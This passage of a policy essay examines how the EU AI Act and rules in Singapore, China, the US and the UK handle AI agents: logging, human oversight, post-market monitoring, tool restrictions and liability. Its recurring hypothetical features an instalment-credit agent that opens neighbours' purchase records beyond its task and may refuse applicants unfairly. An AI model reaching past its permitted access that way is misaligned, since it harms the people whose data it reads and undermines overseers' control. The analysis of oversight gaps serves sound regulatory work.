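| Article | Who must comply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |
| 12 | Provider | That the system can record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | That people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | That it follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers, monitors the system, keeps logs and suspends use if a risk appears |
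| 72 | Provider | That it collects and analyses data on how the system performs after sale |

Separate duties already apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, these providers test how a model behaves inside a scaffold and assess the risk of losing control of it. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents. But they found little in the code about how to control an agent, and nothing on oversight protocols or emergency stops.

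### Accuracy, robustness and logs

Testers can supply some of the numbers that Article 15 calls for. The provider has to declare the agent's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues object that many of the tasks people give to agents have no right answer against which to measure accuracy. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid, for example, must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

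The objection applies only partly to the instalment agent. An instalment plan ends in repayment or default, so the provider can check the agent's decisions to accept, but it never learns whether the refused applicants would have paid. If the agent accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, 95% of its acceptances were correct. Its accuracy over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 66.5%, if every refused applicant would have paid, to 96.5%, if none would have.

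Robustness is easier to show, because the Act concentrates on resilience to errors and faults, and Rabanser and colleagues' fault metric measures something close to that by comparing an agent's accuracy with and without broken tool calls. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this focus too narrow, because an agent can also fail when its objectives shift or when harm builds up over a long interaction. They add that the technical standard for accuracy describes metrics and methods but sets no threshold, so the provider largely decides what level of accuracy is sufficient. An agent could also score well on all these measures and still read other people's data, such as the neighbours' purchase histories.

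Logging is the easiest duty to meet with existing tools. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system later. Tracing toolkits can do this, and an inspector can confirm it by running the agent and reading the logs.

Even if the log shows whose four records the instalment agent read, the inspector can't call reading three of them a breach without a rule about which records are relevant to a credit decision. When Solozobov tried to reconstruct decisions from six trace formats, he could recover the action every time but the policy behind it only half the time. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so a customer who asks in the eighth month why the shop refused credit for the cooker may find that the log has been deleted.

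For the premise about sequences, recording what the agent did is a smaller problem than judging it. The shop can change a setting to log whose records the agent opened. Deciding whether the agent should have opened them requires a written rule or someone's judgement, and Article 12 doesn't provide either.

### Human oversight and the deployer's duties

Article 14 requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues call this naive about agents because it assumes that people can follow what an agent is doing in real time and can stop or undo it.

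How far they are right depends on the action. A clerk can reverse the refusal and offer the customer a plan, but nobody can undo the reading of the neighbours' records. A stop button helps only if someone knows when to use it.

A bigger weakness is that the provider can prove that the stop button works and that the screen displays each decision without showing what share of bad decisions a clerk would miss in ordinary work. The shop could estimate that share by planting errors in the clerk's queue, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, but Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate for the provider to meet.

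*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) also criticises Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as human attention rather than technical infrastructure, such as anomaly detection and automated logging. That seems a little harsh, given that Article 12 requires the logging and Article 14 itself mentions anomalies.

The sources disagree about how much Article 26 requires of a deployer. Reed and colleagues find five concrete duties in it: following the instructions, maintaining competent oversight, ensuring the quality of input data, monitoring with logs, and suspending the system if risks emerge. They regard most of these as duties to take care, but the duty to suspend as absolute. Gardhouse and colleagues read the article as requiring little more than passive observation. On their reading, the provider must design and explain oversight measures, but the deployer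 has no clear duty to implement complex ones. The general duty to follow instructions could close that gap if the instructions are specific enough, but no court has ruled on the question.

On either reading, the shop can do more than the article requires. It could restrict the record tool to the applicant's own file, or attach a hook that rejects any other look-up. Gardhouse and colleagues find it concerning that the Act places such light demands on the party with perhaps the greatest ability to control a deployed agent. This case is almost the reverse of the premise that controls are missing, because the shop has a working control but no clear duty to use it. Extensive duties fall instead on the software company, which can't see the shop's runs.

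The Act's remedy is also coarser than the tools, because the article applies to the agent as a whole. A shop with reason to think that the agent presents a risk must suspend its use. Every applicant would then have to wait because of three look-ups, which a hook could have blocked while the agent kept working. The shop would be free to add the hook and then resume using the agent.

### Monitoring after sale, and who holds the data

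Under Article 72, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance to check whether the system still complies. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring.

This duty could bring to light problems that are too rare for any single deployer to recognise. Suppose the instalment agent reads neighbours' records in one in every 20,000 runs. A shop with 1,000 applications a month would have one such run every 20 months on average, and would probably treat it as a one-off. A provider with data from 200 similar shops would have about ten a month, enough to notice a pattern.

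But the provider needs the shops' traces, and the shops may be unable or unwilling to share them. Participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring complained that privacy law and contracts can prevent this. Summary statistics would be easier to share. For example, a monthly count of runs in which the agent opened more than one customer's record would reveal the pattern without naming anyone, but only if someone had thought to collect that count.

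Gardhouse and colleagues call the general difficulty a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does and none has a complete view of the resulting risks. The companies that make an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories, so the Act mostly leaves their cooperation to contracts. If the credit agency's software returned the neighbours' details in response to a request about the applicant, the cause would lie with a company that provides neither the model nor the agent.

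Divided responsibility also weakens incident reports. Providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system. With agents, that link can be hard to establish because the model, tools and settings all contribute. An agent's provider must investigate, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to tell the regulator what it found.

The July amendment fixes one part of this. Suppose the shop had its refund agent make credit decisions. Because this changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, the shop would legally become the provider. The software company would then have to supply technical documentation, known failure modes and some access for testing. It could avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that customers must not adapt the agent for high-risk uses, and a cautious company presumably will.

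British financial law offers another route. Reed and colleagues describe a regime under which the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The supplier then has to submit annual self-assessments and run scenario tests. Reed and colleagues expect the few major model developers to become candidates for designation as financial firms come to depend on them. The regime would then cover the companies that know most about the models, but it is meant to prevent disruption, so it would do little about an agent that works without failing but reads more than it should.

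EU regulators receive most of their reports under the AI Act before a product goes on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these reports can be accurate when filed and still miss what matters most once an agent is in use. They would prefer continuing visibility into how agents behave.

The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, with work ranging from research policy to enforcement. If all of them spent the whole working day reading traces, at two minutes per trace, they would read 30,000 a day, about as many as three shops would produce if each had the refund agent's workload. Low pay makes it hard for the office to recruit specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues put its base salaries for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

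Regulators will therefore have to rely on samples, on companies' own analysis or on automated supervision. A review for the FCA recommended automated supervision, and Reed and colleagues think real-time oversight is impossible without it. False alarms would be as much of a problem for a supervising program as for any other monitor of rare events.

### From one breach to the next

Regulators normally learn from breaches by finding a failure at one company, working out why it happened and warning the others. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents, because an agent's decisions are so changeable that a single breach reveals little about whether the same service, or a similar one, will repeat it.

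A regulator can learn very little from a small sample about how often an agent breaks the rules. Suppose an inspector reads 100 randomly chosen runs of the instalment agent and finds one in which it opened a neighbour's record. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. At 1,000 applications a month, that could mean anywhere from one breach every few months to more than 50 a month. If an ordinary program had done the same thing, the inspector could have read the code and found the condition that triggers it.

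But an agent's behaviour can occur at a stable rate even when single runs are unpredictable, as the repeated benchmark tests of coding agents showed. The inspector could have the provider restore the state just before the look-up and resume the run 100 times. If the agent opened a neighbour's record in 40 of those runs, the rate in that situation would be somewhere between 30% and 50%, so the breach was not a rare event. Another 100 reruns with a restricted record tool would test the proposed fix. These tests require the same version of the model, an exact copy of the starting state and the provider's cooperation. A regulator who can get all three can learn a good deal from one breach about the risk of another in the same situation.

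Reed and colleagues also warn that agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may converge on the same strategies without any collusion. If they do, a breach at one company might indicate similar breaches at others. A regulator who finds the instalment agent reading neighbours' records should then look next at other lenders that use the same model with similar tools.

Some breaches don't show up in any single run. Whether an agent treats customers from poorer streets unfairly depends on how it treats everyone else. A regulator could test this by submitting 400 pairs of invented applications, with each pair identical except for the street, to a copy of the system. If the agent refused 30% of applications from one kind of street and 40% from the other, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. The regulator would not need a trace or any reasoning text. National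 authorities can already obtain product samples and demand documentation, and these powers, listed by Gardhouse and colleagues, could support such a test.

### Permissions, registers and auditors in other countries

The premise that no coarser rule would work as well seems weakest outside Europe, where several governments have started by regulating things that are easier to check than behaviour. Casper and Mindermann describe two of these approaches.

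Under Singapore's framework for agents, developers should give each agent only the tools it needs. The framework also extends identity management to agents, so that an organisation can track each one and identify who is accountable for it. In China, the internet regulator's 2026 implementation guide calls for a central registration platform where people can look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certification. The industry ministry has separately told deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges.

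In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline.

| Approach | Status | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
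| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Each agent's tools, and who answers for it |
| China's implementation guide | Government guide | An agent's entry in the register |
| US commitments | Voluntary | Whether a company has a safety team and an auditor |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Binding, from December 2027 | Documents, tests, logs and, in some conditions, source code |

These measures differ in how directly they address what an agent does. A register would help someone find the company behind the instalment agent, but it wouldn't show whether the agent read the neighbours' records. The US commitments cover only six large companies, so they don't apply to the shop. Even if an auditor found excellent controls at the company that made the model, the shop could still give the agent a tool with unrestricted access to records.

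Singapore's approach comes closest, because a limit on tools can rule out a breach altogether. If the record tool returns only the applicant's file, the agent can't read the neighbours' files, and an inspector can confirm this by reading the tool's settings and trying a few requests, without having to interpret a trace. Reed and colleagues argue that policies for reviewing decisions afterwards can't be enough for agents, and that companies must use technical means to restrict what an agent can do. Casper and Mindermann report that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation for agents, but it has wider support across governments than most of their other principles.

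Limits on areas of use are just as easy to check but much blunter. A ban on agents in credit decisions would protect the neighbours, but it would also end any decisions the agent makes better or faster than a clerk. The Act's list of high-risk uses is milder because it adds duties instead of forbidding the use, but even a list can be hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

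California and New York have avoided this problem by imposing duties on large developers, whatever their systems are for. A regulator can tell fairly easily whether a company is large, but a small company can build or deploy a very capable agent and fall outside the rules.

Coarse limits help less when the harm comes from an action the agent must be free to take. The instalment agent must be able to refuse people, and no permission setting separates a fair refusal from an unfair one. A lawmaker could require a person to confirm each refusal. This is easy to verify on paper, but whether it helps depends on how carefully that person reviews them.

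### Liability for harm

A lawmaker can also leave conduct alone and make somebody pay for the harm. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove the harm and its cause, but not that anyone was careless. A company that spends $x$ on precautions then faces a total cost of

$$x + q\,h(x)\,L$$

Here $h(x)$ is the probability of harm given those precautions, $L$ is the size of the loss, and $q$ is the chance that the victim gets compensation. If $q$ is 1, the company bears the whole expected loss, so it has a reason to restrict its agent's tools even if no regulator looks at a trace.

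This should work well for losses that victims notice. A customer who pays twice for a cooker has a bank statement to prove it. The neighbours will probably never learn that an agent read their purchase histories, so for them $q$ is close to zero. For the refused customer, $q$ is somewhere in between, because she knows about the refusal but not what led to it.

The law also has to determine who is liable when an agent causes harm. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns against simply copying the law on human agents. Under that law, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is less likely to be liable the more autonomous the agent is, so a company could escape liability by failing to control its AI. Kolt suggests considering each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it instead. For the neighbours' records, this would suggest holding liable the shop, which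 could have restricted the tool, and the software company, which could have sold it with restrictions. Punishing the agent itself would be pointless, because an AI agent doesn't by default value money or freedom.

If the law requires proof of negligence, a court has to judge how carefully a company selected and supervised its agent, which again requires measuring conduct. Kolt adds that negligence liability normally covers only foreseeable harm, which may not suit agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. A higher standard of care for specialised agents could also discourage the best-resourced developers from building them.

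For now, Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A court could apply this standard to the neighbours' records without knowing anything about the model, because a clerk who read them before deciding on someone else's cooker would obviously have done wrong.

The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, so they have to base claims on other laws. Data protection law is promising because it holds an organisation responsible for the result whether a person or a machine made the decision. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence.

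Under such a rule, nobody has to find the decisive step in a trace or divide the blame between model and tools to hold the organisation responsible, though somebody still has to discover the discrimination. According to Reed and colleagues, the rule is also less strict in practice than it sounds, because regulators tend to be lenient with companies that followed their guidance.

Liability compensates victims only if the defendant can pay, and a small business may not be able to pay a large claim. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem regardless of how insurers set their premiums, but it wouldn't help victims who don't know they have a claim.

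### Duties that lead to new tools, and what they cost

Tools may be missing because nobody has had to buy them. Reed and colleagues give an example from British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to make sure their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access to data. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial firms. If the law required lenders to obtain a record of every file that an agent opened, software companies that wanted lenders' business would probably provide one.

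The AI Act's history is less encouraging. Lawmakers set the duties in 2024 and expected the standards to follow, but the standards were late and the EU postponed the deadline. Companies seem more likely to build the tools a duty requires when they can tell what would count as compliance. Suppliers of outsourced services knew what access an auditor wanted, but Reed and colleagues find companies reluctant to build safeguards for agents when they can't tell whether the safeguards will work or meet the regulator's expectations.

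Gardhouse and Oueslati want the coming standards to settle some of these questions, including how to meet the oversight duty when an agent acts autonomously and how to apply accuracy and robustness requirements to tasks with no clear right answer. They also ask the AI Office to clarify whether model providers bear any responsibility for harm that arises only when agents interact.

Closer monitoring creates privacy risks, because a regulator who collected full traces from every lender would hold a large archive of people's finances. Reference numbers and counts would be enough evidence for the neighbours' records, but the regulator would need the text of a misleading email.

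Detailed duties also favour large companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the business. A bank could easily afford a full reliability profile after every update, but a shop with one agent might stop using it or buy whatever the largest supplier offers. Providers could spread the cost across their customers by testing common configurations once, though a shop that changed its tools or prompts would still have to test some things itself.

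### What survives of the four premises

For a rule on conduct to work, breaches need to be detected only often enough to make them unprofitable. The more serious worry is that the company with the most to lose from a finding usually decides how closely anyone investigates. Mandatory logs and outside tests both help reduce that conflict of interest.

Current tools can record most of the sequences of agent actions that matter, if deployers turn on the right settings and the companies involved share their records. Classifying those sequences is still hard when nobody has written down what the agent was expected to need. The same is true of human clerks, although a supervisor can ask a clerk for a reason and expect the answer to be at least partly true.

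Deployers can already restrict an agent's tools and block single calls, and the AI Act requires surprisingly few controls from them. The lack of measurement and control tools does make regulation harder in other cases, because deployers cannot change a closed model's dispositions and nobody can undo a disclosure. It also makes human oversight harder to regulate in one respect, because providers can show that a person is able to intervene without anyone knowing how often that person would.

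Coarser rules can prevent or remedy many of these harms just as well. Restricting the agent's record tool protects the neighbours better than any monitor, and liability covers losses that customers can see and prove. The remaining harms are those that victims cannot notice and that an agent causes through actions it must be free to take, such as an unfair refusal or a subtly misleading email. A regulator could get much of the evidence of unfair refusals from matched applications. This requires no new technology, but it does require staff, money and a legal duty that is in force, which the instalment agent will not have until December 2027.
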